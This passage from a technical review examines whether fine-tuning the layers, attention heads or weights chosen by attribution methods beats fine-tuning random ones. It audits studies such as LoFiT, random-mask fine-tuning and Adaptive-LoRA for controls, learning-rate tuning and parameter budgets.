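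The 11 highest-scoring layers gave the worst result. The best set contained those 11 plus layers 14, 15 and 24, its three lowest-scoring layers. Removing layers 30 to 32 from the best set instead made little difference, although layer 31 had the highest score in the network. Lei and colleagues interpret the threshold of 4 as a boundary between specialised and unspecialised layers. But the top 11 did far worse than the other set of 11, the opposite of what we would expect if higher-scoring layers were more useful.

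The middle layers are a stronger control than their label suggests, because nine of the 11 are also in the set that leaves out layers 30 to 32. The two sets' scores on number theory differ by about 1.8 points, or ten problems out of 540, which could easily be chance. Choosing layers by a simple depth rule, without an autoencoder, therefore came close to the other set's score on the target subject, though it improved fewer of the other subjects.

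Lei and colleagues chose the best scale separately for each set, which is equivalent to tuning each arm's learning rate. They also report searching for a scale for the full-depth update, but they don't give the range. The range could matter because they suggest that the number of layers times the best scale stays near 11.2. For 34 layers, that would mean a scale of about 0.33, far below the 0.7 to 1.2 range they tested on the 14-layer set. Their sets of 16 and 17 layers don't fit this pattern, but a full-depth run at 0.33 would still be an important baseline.

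They compared the scales on the same 540 problems used for the final score, and they tried more than 30 configurations. Multiplying the reported p-value of 0.0007 by 30 to account for these attempts still gives only about 0.02, so the gain over the original model is probably real. The test doesn't show whether these layers beat other layers, and it doesn't account for variation between seeds because it covers only one training run.

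Random layer subsets would be unusually easy to add here because the task vector already exists. Each control would need only a search over scales and an evaluation, with no new training. With 19 random sets of 14 layers, the rank test could show whether the autoencoder score selects layers better than chance.

The same paper also used autoencoder features to filter the task vector before adding it to the selected layers. The filtered vector gave no significant gains, and Lei and colleagues conclude that autoencoders help to decide where to edit but not what to add. However, filtering left only 2 to 3.5 per cent of the vector's size, so testing whether the filter kept the wrong directions would require a comparison at equal size.

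### Training the half with the largest gradients

Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested a simpler form of attribution. The method runs five batches of training data through the model, adds up the size of the gradient in each layer, and applies LoRA only to the half of the layers with the largest totals. Saket compared it with full-depth LoRA on many models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using instruction-following data, 200 training steps and three seeds.

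Training took 15.8 to 27.8 per cent less time on the ten models in the timing experiment, with a mean saving of 23.1 per cent. This supports the claim that the method is faster, but not the claim that gradients found the right layers, because leaving out any half of the adapters saves time. Training only the adapters in the last half of the layers would probably save the most, since it needs the shortest backward pass.

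Saket also reports that benchmark scores stayed close to those of full-depth LoRA. On a general-knowledge test, they ranged from 2.2 points lower to 1.8 points higher. The test had only 200 questions, so 2.2 points is about four questions, and the test could miss a small but real loss.

A comparison at equal training time was less favourable. Saket gave the selected layers 25 per cent more steps, to use up the time they had saved, and measured the loss on held-out data:

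| Model | Full-depth LoRA | Selected half, equal time | Increase in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.311 | 0.368 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.309 | 0.354 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.716 | 10 |

Full-depth LoRA thus learned the training task better in the same time. Saket calls the difference slight and points to the benchmark scores, which were broadly similar for the Qwen models and incomplete for Llama. But the benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and held-out loss is the closest measure of what the models were trained to do. The saved time isn't a clear advantage for a practitioner who wants the best fit to new data.

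The comparison may also have put the selected layers at a disadvantage, because both arms used the same learning rate and training fewer layers often allows a higher one. Saket varied the rate in a separate search on Qwen2.5-3B, which reached the quality of full-depth LoRA 3.8 times faster. That search also changed the ranks and the types of adapted matrices, so the speedup can't be attributed to layer selection alone.

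The parameter budgets are unclear too. Saket estimates that the method reduces the number of trainable parameters by 4 to 16 per cent, but halving the number of layers at the same rank should reduce it by about half. The study has neither an arm that adapts a random half of the layers nor a full-depth arm at a matched budget. In a later test on Qwen2.5-3B, coding and mathematics performance improved as the share of adapted layers rose from 25 to 50 to 75 per cent, which suggests that the number of layers mattered, at least on that model.

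### Which claims weakened and which held

None of these four studies compared attributed layers with random ones, and their other controls varied:

| Study | Other layers tested | Matched budgets | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Nine separate layers | Yes, between single layers | Edit settings tuned at layer 6 only |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Early, middle and late blocks | Yes, in both directions | No learning-rate search reported |
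| Lei and colleagues | Six sets chosen by score or depth | Only between the sets of 11 layers | Scale tuned for each set |
| Saket | All layers | No | Same settings in both arms |

The claim that location matters had the strongest support. Differences between blocks often exceeded 20 points, and several persisted under both budget matches and appeared in other model families. A large, repeatable gap between two blocks of equal size is enough to establish this claim without random subsets.

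The experiments weakened the claim that attribution identifies the best location. Causal tracing hardly helped to choose a layer for each fact, and the layers with the highest autoencoder scores gave the worst result in the comparison that tested them. These failures don't rule out every attribution method. The layers Pang and colleagues selected beat random layers on retention in all four of their models, although their selection score doesn't use causal tracing.

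Whether training a well-chosen part of the network beats training at full depth depends on the outcome measured. Full-depth LoRA was clearly better for using new facts in new contexts, and it reached a lower loss in the same training time. Smaller sets of layers trained faster and were sometimes better at not applying new knowledge where it didn't belong. A paper that reports only one of these outcomes can make either approach look better.

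## Chosen parameters and heads against random ones: what the experiments found

Attribution methods can also pick parts much smaller than a layer. Some rank attention heads, the parallel units that each produce one slice of an attention block's output, and others rank individual weights. The control is then a random set of heads or a random mask over the weights. These controls differ from a random layer subset in several ways that affect the result.

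### How the control changes below the layer level

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained small additions to 32 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2-7B. There are about 5 × 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 32 heads from 1,024, compared with 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers from 32. Nobody can train every subset of heads, as Pasichnyk did with seven layer groups, but the rank test doesn't need more random draws for heads than for layers, because its smallest possible p-value depends only on how many random sets the researcher trains.

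Overlap between the random and targeted sets is less of a problem for heads than for layers. A random set of 32 heads contains on average one of the 32 targeted heads, which shrinks the measured gap by about 3 per cent. When eight layers out of 32 are chosen, overlap shrinks the gap by 25 per cent.

How many layers a selection covers matters more. On average, 32 random heads fall in about 21 of the 32 layers, and 96 random heads miss only one layer. A random mask over thousands of individual weights reaches every layer. High-scoring heads often cluster, and Yin and colleagues found that theirs were concentrated in groups of neighbouring layers. If a clustered selection does worse than random heads, the attribution may still have found the best heads in those layers, and the selection may have done worse because it left the other layers untouched. A researcher can test this by drawing as many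 random heads from each layer as the targeted set contains there.

Random draws should also vary less as the units get smaller. Two random masks over a million weights contain almost the same mix of layers and weight sizes, so their scores should differ mainly because of the training seed. Two random sets of 32 heads can differ a lot, so repeated draws matter more for heads than for weights.

### Random masks and their learning rates

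Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested how few weights a model needs for fine-tuning when the weights are chosen at random. They drew a random mask over the query and value matrices of three OPT language models, trained the unmasked weights and froze everything else. Each of their 11 tasks had 1,000 training examples. They searched six learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.1, for every method, budget and task, and averaged the results of three runs.

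The table gives the average score over the 11 tasks. The shares are percentages of the whole model.

| Trained parameters | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 (0.05 to 0.24%) | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 10% | 63.3 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

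On the largest model, training 0.01 per cent of the weights (1.3 million) worked as well as full fine-tuning, and training a tenth as many gave a score less than a point lower. The smallest model needed a larger share, and its score fell by more than five points when training was limited to 0.001 per cent of its weights, or about 1,250.

The tie with LoRA is a little weaker than these averages suggest. The CB task has only 56 test questions. On OPT-1.3b, the random 0.1 per cent scored 89.9 on it and LoRA scored 78.6, a difference of about six questions. Without CB, LoRA leads by 1.1 points on OPT-1.3b and 0.5 on OPT-13b, and the two still tie on OPT-125m.

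Random masks needed very high learning rates. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the best rate for OPT-13b rose from 0.00001 with 10 per cent of the weights to 0.1 with 0.001 per cent, so both changed by a factor of 10,000. Full fine-tuning did best at 0.000001. Xu and Zhang note that earlier research typically treated random masking as a weak baseline, and they say the learning rate is the key to its success.

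They explain the high rates with a linear model that has more weights than training examples. Let $X$ hold the features of $n$ examples, $y$ the targets and $M$ a diagonal matrix that keeps each weight with probability $p$. Training minimises

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - XMw\rVert^2.$$

Gradient descent converges from every starting point only if the learning rate satisfies

$$\eta < \frac{2n}{\lambda_1},$$

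where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $MX^\top XM$. Xu and Zhang prove that each eigenvalue of this matrix stays close to $p$ times its value without the mask, up to an error term that is relatively small when the weights greatly outnumber the examples. Keeping a hundredth of the weights therefore raises the highest stable rate by a factor of about 100.

This shows why a high learning rate is safe with a sparse mask, but sparsity also makes a high rate necessary. Suppose the model's output has to rise by 1, and moving any weight by some amount raises the output by the same amount. With 10,000 trainable weights, each has to move by only 0.0001, but with 100, each has to move by 0.01. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the sparser mask needs a rate 100 times higher to finish in the same number of steps. The sparser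 model also ends up further from the original, at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Xu and Zhang found that sparser masks led to more distant solutions in real networks too. Training for more epochs at a low rate also raised the scores of sparse masks, so the shorter runs had learned too slowly to fit the data, rather than overfitting it.

At the smallest budget, the search may still not have tried high enough learning rates. With 0.001 per cent of OPT-13b's weights, the highest rate tested was the best on nine of the 11 tasks. A later test on Llama 2-7B used a finer grid that went up to 0.5, and the best rate at this budget was 0.05 on all four tasks.

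A random mask needs to include more weights when there is more training data. On MultiRC, a reading task, training a random 0.01 per cent of OPT-1.3b's weights on 1,000 examples scored 68.8, slightly above full fine-tuning at 67.6. With the full set of about 27,300 examples, the same share scored 74.5, while full fine-tuning scored 81.2. Training a random 0.1 per cent on the full set scored 80.1, above LoRA's 78.3. A random baseline that looks adequate on a small sample can therefore fall behind on the full dataset unless its parameter budget grows.

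Xu and Zhang also compared scattered weights with whole columns of the weight matrices at the same budget, again with a separate learning-rate search. Scattered weights had the higher average in 24 of 27 combinations of model and budget. At 0.001 per cent of OPT-13b, the gap was 3.7 points. Attribution methods often choose neurons or heads, which correspond to whole rows or columns, so a random mask over single weights would have an advantage unrelated to attribution. The control should therefore draw units of the same shape as the targeted ones.

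The study did not test weights chosen by attribution. It shows that a well-tuned random baseline is hard to beat on these tasks, but not whether a good selection could beat it. Xu and Zhang also don't say whether they drew a new mask for each of their three runs. At these budgets the choice of random mask probably matters little, except perhaps in the smallest model.

### Random weights against LoRA

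*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpaRTA, a fine-tuning method that trains a random selection of a model's weights. It selects each weight independently with a set probability. The method stores the positions of the selected weights and a trainable change for each, then adds the changes to the model after training. The embedding tables stay frozen, and the new classification head is fully trainable.

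Rios and colleagues compared SpaRTA with LoRA at nearly equal parameter budgets on models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. On IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the two methods scored within 0.3 percentage points on all four models. This is a weak test, because training only the classification head gave 92.7 to 95.8 per cent, and full fine-tuning gave 96.3 to 97.4.

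Seven GLUE tasks left more room for differences, at least on the smaller model. The table averages the seven reported scores.

| Arm | Gemma-2-2b-it | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| Random 5% | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Random 0.5% | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Random, same budget as LoRA | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Classification head only | 56.2 | 84.2 |

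LoRA was slightly ahead on Gemma, and random weights were slightly ahead on Mistral, but neither lead means much. On QNLI, for example, SpaRTA on Gemma scored 79.8 with 5 per cent of the weights, 72.9 with 0.5 per cent and 79.8 again with 0.037 per cent. This seven-point dip suggests that noise or the training settings can move a single score by far more than the gap between the methods.

Rios and colleagues suggest from these results that the number of independent trainable parameters is what matters, and not necessarily the structure of the update. They add that the weight changes in two published instruction-tuned models have full or nearly full rank, so fine-tuning doesn't naturally produce low-rank updates. But rank counts every direction in which a matrix differs from zero, however slightly. A full-rank change could still be concentrated almost entirely in a few directions, so the singular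 values would be a better test. The number of parameters didn't matter much here either, since a hundredfold difference in the number of trainable parameters changed the averages by only about one point.

Rios and colleagues also found that training fewer weights reduced overfitting until the training and validation losses converged together, and that training even fewer made the model underfit.

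### Attention heads in LoFiT

LoFiT selects heads by training. In the first stage, Yin and colleagues multiply each head's output by $1 + A$, where $A$ is a vector of trainable numbers that start near zero. They train all these vectors briefly on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. A head's attribution score is the length of its vector $A$. In the second stage, they discard these vectors, keep the highest-scoring heads, and learn one offset vector to add to each one's output. For 32 heads in Llama 2-7B, the second stage trains only 4,096 numbers.

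As a control, they trained offsets for the same number of randomly chosen heads. They tested on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; MQuAKE, which requires reasoning from an altered fact; and CLUTRR, which asks how family members are related. Each cell gives accuracy with random heads, then with selected heads.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 55.2, 60.5 | 65.2, 69.4 | 86.0, 86.7 |
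| Llama 2-7B | 46.6, 58.1 | 71.9, 73.4 | 88.0, 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | 54.3, 56.7 | 67.1, 76.2 | 90.7, 89.7 |

Selected heads outperformed random heads in eight of the nine comparisons, and the average targeting effect was 3.9 points. The effect was 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE but only 0.5 on CLUTRR, where random heads already scored 86 to 91 per cent.

Yin and colleagues tested two other ways to draw random heads, one taking an equal number from every layer and the other favouring important layers. Both worked worse than the uniform draw, so the reported baseline is the strongest of the three. The draw favouring important layers is the study's closest equivalent to a depth-matched control, and its poor result makes it less likely that the selected heads did better merely because they were in important layers.

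They also compared several selection rules at the same budget:

| Selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heads from the layer that best predicts correct answers | 67.2 |
| Random heads | 69.4 |
| Heads with the largest offsets after training all of them | 69.9 |
| Heads that best predict correct answers one by one | 71.9 |
| LoFiT | 73.4 |

The layer-based rule put nearly all of its budget into a single layer, and on average it did worse than random heads. It beat them on MQuAKE in all three models, but on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B it scored 31.5 per cent against their 54.3. Random heads are spread across many more layers, which may be why they did better overall. The rule based on offsets from a short training run beat random selection by only half a point, so such a run doesn't guarantee a good selection.

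Yin and colleagues also ran the wrong-task control, training models on each task with the heads that LoFiT had selected for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, every model did better with the heads selected for the task it was trained on. Using another task's heads lowered performance by as much as ten percentage points on TruthfulQA but made little difference on CLUTRR. The wrong-task heads came from the same selection procedure, so the result is good evidence that the selection scores contain information about the task and don't just favour heads that are easy to train.

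The random heads may have been trained at a poor learning rate, however. Yin and colleagues searched over rates for LoFiT and chose different ones for different models, tasks and numbers of heads, but they report no separate search for random heads. An offset in a head that strongly affects the answer changes the output more than the same offset elsewhere, so random heads could well need a higher rate. They also don't state how many random sets they drew. With only 32 heads in a set, one unlucky draw could account for part of the 11.5-point gap on TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B, although it is unlikely to explain why the chosen heads won eight comparisons out of nine.

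The experiments also compared LoFiT with LoRA, which trains every layer. With 10 per cent of the heads, LoFiT averaged 75.9 on Gemma-7B, 74.1 on Llama 2-7B and 75.6 on Llama 2-13B, against 77.1, 72.6 and 75.1 for LoRA with a learning rate tuned for each task. LoFiT's final model changes less than 1/200 as many parameters as LoRA's, which is good evidence for the efficiency claim. On a second group of commonsense, question-answering and arithmetic tasks, LoRA scored 1.3 points higher on both Llama models.

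After training on TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 60.5 on three other benchmarks with LoFiT and 58.8 with LoRA, compared with 60.0 before training. The experiment did not test LoFiT with randomly chosen heads, so its advantage over LoRA could come entirely from training so few parameters.

### Predicting which weights will matter

Fine-tuning can change which parts of a model matter for a task, so in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to predict the attribution scores the model will have after fine-tuning.

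They first train a copy very lightly, on 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate. The difference between the copy and the original gives a direction of change, $\Delta\theta$. They then ask how the attribution score $E$ of each weight would change if the model moved $K$ times as far in that direction. With $S$ as the gradient of $E$ with respect to the parameters, their estimate is

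$$E_{\text{future}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac12\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

This is the trapezium rule, which multiplies the average slope at the two ends of the path by its length. They average the estimate over ten values of $K$ because they don't know how far training will go.

The paper uses the scores in two ways on Mistral-7B. One version trains only the top-scoring 20 per cent of individual weights, which the paper calls neurons. The other gives higher LoRA ranks to higher-scoring matrices. The random baselines train the same number of weights or use the same list of ranks, but select the weights or assign the ranks at random. Below, "static" means ordinary attribution on the original model, and "light training" means ordinary attribution on the lightly trained copy.

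| Selection | Weights: logic | Weights: arithmetic | LoRA ranks: logic | LoRA ranks: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Static | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| After light training | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For single weights on arithmetic, the restriction effect was 28 points and the targeting effect of the predicted scores was 55. Static attribution scored only 12 points above random selection on arithmetic and slightly below it on logic. Most of the gain on arithmetic therefore came from attribution that used some training on the task. Light training alone came close to the full prediction on the easier tasks, but its scores fell behind as Chen and colleagues lengthened the arithmetic problems from two to seven digits and from one to six steps.

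These are the largest targeting effects in any study here, but the learning rate makes them hard to interpret. Every arm used the standard rate of 0.00001. In Xu and Zhang's experiments on Llama 2-7B, a model of similar size, full fine-tuning did best at a tenth of that rate on three of four tasks, and LoRA did best at 10 to 100 times that rate. If Mistral behaves similarly, the rate was too high for full fine-tuning and too low for every LoRA arm. The full fine-tuning score of 15.7 per cent on two- to five-digit arithmetic also looks more like a failed run than a fair baseline.

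A learning rate that is too low favours the arm with more influential weights. Harder tasks need larger weight changes, so a low rate would also widen the gap as the arithmetic got longer, as Chen and colleagues observed. Searching over learning rates, or training the random arm for longer, would show how much of the 55-point gap remains.

The random control for LoRA ranks may also fail to match the parameter budget. Shuffling the ranks keeps their average at 8, but at equal rank, an adapter on a full MLP matrix has several times as many parameters as one on a single attention head's query matrix. Shuffling only among matrices of the same shape would keep the budget fixed.

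The predicted scores also have a setting, $K$, that the random arm lacks. Chen and colleagues report that the best range for $K$ depends on the task. If they chose $K$ by looking at the final accuracy, the targeted arm had more attempts at a good result than the random arm.

The comparison with random selection and the main results table disagree on language understanding. In the comparison, selection by predicted scores reaches 96.3 per cent for single weights and 97.6 for LoRA ranks, against 95.0 and 96.9 for random selection. The main table reports 86.3 and 87.6 for the same two versions, exactly ten points lower, although the logic and arithmetic figures agree. The small lead over random selection holds if all the language-understanding figures in one table are off by ten points. If only the two figures for predicted scores are wrong in the comparison, random selection was about nine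 points better.

### Knowledge planted in a known place

When fine-tuning the targeted weights does only as well as fine-tuning random ones, either the attribution method identified the wrong weights, or it identified the right ones and training them gave no advantage. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if the researcher knows where in the model the knowledge is stored.

Unlearning studies have tried to establish the true location of a model's knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, explains that attribution can't establish this, because testing one attribution method against another measures only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store the knowledge before the model sees the data. It works at the level of single parameters, and it criticises an earlier method of planting knowledge for training the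 selected neurons without balancing this against general language modelling.

When knowledge has been planted in known weights, a researcher can try to make the model forget it by training one of three equally sized sets of weights: the planted weights, the weights that attribution picks, or random weights. If training the planted weights works no better than training random ones, even perfect attribution wouldn't help with unlearning. If training the planted weights works better than training random ones but training the attributed weights doesn't, attribution failed to find where the knowledge was planted.

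Existing evidence is unfavourable to attribution. *LACUNA* cites Hase and colleagues on editing, and a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues (a different Lee from the learning-rate study), for the finding that success in editing and unlearning isn't causally related to targeting the parameters that localisation selects. These results may not carry over to learning new tasks, because forgetting a fact only requires disrupting the model's answer, which may be possible in many places. Planted knowledge may also be more concentrated than what a model picks up in ordinary pre-training.

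### When selection seems to help

Selection clearly outperformed random choice in LoFiT and *Beyond Static Interpretability*, but neither study reports a separate learning-rate search for its random arm. Ploner and Akbik tuned the learning rate for every arm and found almost no difference on average between random weights and the best gradient-based selection. Learning-rate tuning might explain the disagreement, but this is an inference, because the studies also used different models, tasks, budgets and scores.

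Selection is probably more useful when the budget is very small. Ploner and Akbik varied the budget directly, and on their name-finding task the advantage of selected weights disappeared when they trained ten times as many. LoFiT's comparison with random heads used about 3 per cent of the heads, and on two tasks its accuracy stopped improving once 10 to 20 per cent of the heads were trained. Random heads might catch up at that point, but Yin and colleagues don't report a random comparison there. *Beyond Static Interpretability* is a possible exception, since selection did better than random choice even with a fifth of the weights trained.

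Selection can help more on hard tasks. In LoFiT, chosen heads had almost no advantage over random ones on CLUTRR, where random heads did well. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, the advantage of targeting was far larger on arithmetic than on logic. Neither study isolates difficulty as the cause, because the tasks also differ in data and format.

The best-supported condition is that the scores are computed after some training. Chen and colleagues kept the model, budget and learning rate fixed and changed only the source of the scores. Selecting parameters with scores computed after light training gave much better arithmetic results than using scores from the original model. The selection in LoFiT also involved training on the task. However, training isn't always necessary, since heads that Yin and colleagues chose by probing the original model still beat random heads by 2.5 points.

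The learning-rate explanation would take the least compute to test with LoFiT. Its TruthfulQA runs each use 326 training questions for five epochs, or 1,630 question passes. Training the selected heads and 19 random sets at three learning rates each would take 60 runs and fewer than 100,000 question passes, about the same as one epoch on one of the larger GLUE datasets.

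## Auditing one published result and planning the missing runs

Zuo and colleagues' method, Adaptive-LoRA, trains LoRA matrices only in the layers with the highest ablation scores. Several controls that matter for judging it are in the appendices, and the results of some support the method while others count against it.

The main result is for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 10,000 commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks. LoRA+ is a variant of LoRA that trains the matrix $B$ at a higher learning rate than $A$.

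| Rank | LoRA, 28 layers | LoRA+, 28 layers | Adaptive-LoRA, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| 8 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| 16 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| 32 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

The headline result is a 2.2-point gain over ordinary LoRA at rank 16. The gain over LoRA+ is 1.2 points. An appendix adds three methods from continual-learning research. The best, TreeLoRA, scores 58.7, which reduces the gain to 0.4 points.

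The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point gap. The benchmarks contain 7,500 questions in total, which gives the gap a standard error of about 0.8 points, and all eight scores went up. Luck in the training run is harder to rule out because every run in the table used seed 42. The calibration appendix helps a little by reporting five more runs of Adaptive-LoRA on the same model at rank 16, with layers chosen from 10 to 100 inputs instead of 250. These runs scored between 59.4 and 59.9. The selected layers therefore have six results above 59, but full-depth LoRA has only one result to compare them with.

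### The parameter budget

The adapters cover the query, key and value matrices, which comes to 6,656 trainable parameters per layer for each unit of rank. Two pairs of runs nearly match in budget:

| Adaptive-LoRA | Parameters | Accuracy | Full-depth LoRA | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 851,968 | 59.1 | Rank 4 | 745,472 | 48.5 |
| Rank 32 | 1,703,936 | 62.2 | Rank 8 | 1,490,944 | 53.1 |

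The lead grows to 10.6 and 9.1 points when the budgets are close, so unequal budgets don't explain the headline gain. But these large leads mostly reflect rank. Going from rank 4 to rank 32 raises the score by about 12 points in both arms, while going from 28 layers to eight at a fixed rank changes it by at most 2.2 points. We need to know why rank matters so much before crediting the choice of layers with a ten-point lead.

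A shortage of trainable parameters is an unlikely reason. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, full-depth LoRA at rank 4 could hold about 1.5 million bits, about 75 times the 20,000 bits in the answers to 10,000 four-option questions. That margin is wide, even though the model has to learn more than a list of answers and the two-bit figure comes from long training on artificial data.

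### The learning rate and the scaling factor

Zuo and colleagues trained every arm at a learning rate of 0.0001 and don't report searching over other rates. They give α as 16 at rank 8 and 32 at rank 16, twice the rank in both cases, but don't state it for ranks 4 and 32.

If α was always twice the rank, the LoRA multiplier stayed at 2. According to the analysis by Chen and colleagues, doubling the rank at a fixed multiplier and learning rate roughly doubles how far an early training step moves the layer's output. Raising the rank would therefore have worked partly like raising the learning rate, and a learning rate that was somewhat low for rank 32 would have been much too low for rank 4. We would then expect the steep rise in the first table.

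If α was instead fixed at 32, the rise would need another explanation, because Thinking Machines found that learning curves for different ranks start out identical when α is fixed. How to interpret the paper's main table therefore depends on α, which the paper does not report.

Other evidence also suggests a low learning rate. Short LoRA runs tend to need higher rates, and three epochs of 10,000 examples make only 469 updates at the stated batch size of 64, or 117 if the four GPUs combined their batches into 256, as the paper also describes. LoRA+ beat ordinary LoRA at every rank, possibly because $B$ was learning too slowly, although LoRA+ might simply be a better method. In the Gemma sweep by Lee and colleagues, LoRA at a rate of 0.00011 scored almost five points below its peak, but this is weak evidence because that sweep used mathematics problems and rank 128.

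A low learning rate can also produce large but misleading gains for a new method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested many variants across a range of learning rates. At a rate of 0.000001, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent on grade-school mathematics, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8 per cent. Across the whole range, however, ordinary LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants.

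It is hard to attribute the headline gain to the learning rate, though. If 0.0001 was too low, training eight layers instead of 28 should have made the model learn even less, but it scored higher. A rate too high for full-depth LoRA would explain why fewer layers did better, but then raising the rank should have hurt, at least if α was twice the rank. The training losses are also inconclusive. Adaptive-LoRA had a lower loss after 500 steps, at 0.82 against 0.91, but all methods finished between 0.42 and 0.45. (Zuo and colleagues place step 500 in the first epoch, which has only 156 updates at a batch size of 64, so they may have been counting smaller batches.) A learning-rate sweep might close the gap, or it might raise both arms' scores and leave the gap unchanged.

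The choice of matrices also makes full-depth LoRA a weak baseline. Every arm adapted only the attention matrices, although Thinking Machines got better results by adapting the MLP blocks. The comparison between arms is fair because they all share this limitation, but it doesn't show whether the method would beat the best full-depth LoRA available. The layer score also doesn't match what is trained, since it includes the effect of zeroing an MLP block that the adapters never change.

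### Random layers

The main text compares the selected layers with random ones on a 36-layer model trained on 3,000 Chinese instructions. The measure is perplexity, so lower is better. An appendix gives the full results. For most of the budgets, the table shows the perplexity of the highest-scoring layers, then how far each control came out above or below it:

| Layers trained | Highest-scoring layers | Random layers | First layers | Last layers |
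|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | +3.57 | +0.01 | +3.81 |
| 8 | 17.11 | +2.37 | +0.21 | +2.68 |
| 12 | 12.32 | +4.10 | +1.74 | +2.68 |
| 16 | 10.31 | +1.54 | +1.40 | +1.72 |
| 24 | 7.91 | +0.45 | +0.01 | +1.16 |
| 32 | 6.32 | −0.02 | −0.29 | +0.76 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 25.0 per cent gain that Zuo and colleagues emphasise is the 4.10-point gap at 12 layers, the largest gap at any budget they tried. The gains at 8 and 16 layers are 12 and 13 per cent. Interpolating between them gives a gain of about 13 per cent at 12 layers, so part of the 25 per cent may be noise. The paper gives one figure per budget for random layers and doesn't report how many subsets or seeds it used. With a single random subset, the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.5.

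The first layers of the network are a tougher control. They match the selected layers when four or 24 layers are trained, come within about 1 per cent at eight, and do better at 32. This makes sense if the scores mostly pick early layers. In an analysis of the 0.5B model, layers 0, 1 and 2 ranked in the top seven for all four datasets. But the selected layers beat the first ones by 12 per cent at both 12 and 16 layers, so choosing layers by score may help in that range.

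In the last row of the table, training all 36 layers gives a perplexity of 5.75, less than half the 12.32 from training the best 12. On this dataset, the choice of layers helped, but training more of them helped much more. The paper doesn't state whether the evaluation texts were kept out of training, so the perplexities may partly measure how well each model memorised them.

Zuo and colleagues compared random layers on accuracy in only one row of an appendix about calibration data. On Qwen-3B, with 5,000 training examples, accuracy was 75.2 per cent with layers scored on the same instruction dataset as the training data, and 70.2 per cent with random layers. A five-point targeting effect would be substantial, but the row doesn't give the number of layers, the number of random draws or the dataset used to train the random arm, and the table has no full-depth run.

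The same table contains a wrong-task control, in which layers scored on programming instructions were trained on the general ones and reached 73.5 per cent. If the random arm also trained on the general instructions, the wrong-task layers retained 3.3 points of the 5-point advantage over random selection. Most of the advantage would then come from layers that are useful for both datasets, and only about a third from matching the layers to the task. This fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on task-specific selection, though a few single runs can't establish the proportions.

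Zuo and colleagues also defend the scores by showing that they agree with each layer's contribution after training. The rank correlation was about 0.63 with adapters on the query, key and value matrices, and almost 0.9 with adapters on query and value alone. But *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) distinguishes the layers a model already depends on, which ablation measures, from the layers where the optimiser makes its largest updates. Only training runs can measure how much the model improves when a given layer is trained, because neither of these quantities is that improvement.

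### Regularisation

Zuo and colleagues suggest that their method acts as a regulariser, since training losses end up similar while test accuracies differ. That is a reasonable reading of those runs, but the early lead in training loss looks more like easier optimisation than regularisation. Models also improve as they get more trainable parameters, both in the rise with rank and in the perplexity table.

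The paper includes no penalty on weight changes, no early stopping and no interpolation with the original weights. It also doesn't measure whether Adaptive-LoRA retains earlier abilities.

### Other models and repeated runs

The main comparison covers six models, all at rank 16 with about 30 per cent of layers selected. An appendix reports some configurations repeated with three seeds.

| Model | Full-depth LoRA | Adaptive-LoRA | Gain, seed 42 | Mean gain, three seeds |
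|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.1 | 38.6 | +1.5 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.9 | 59.1 | +2.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9 | 68.8 | +1.9 | see below |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 61.2 | 62.4 | +1.2 | not run |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0.0 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 87.1 | −0.2 | +0.23 |

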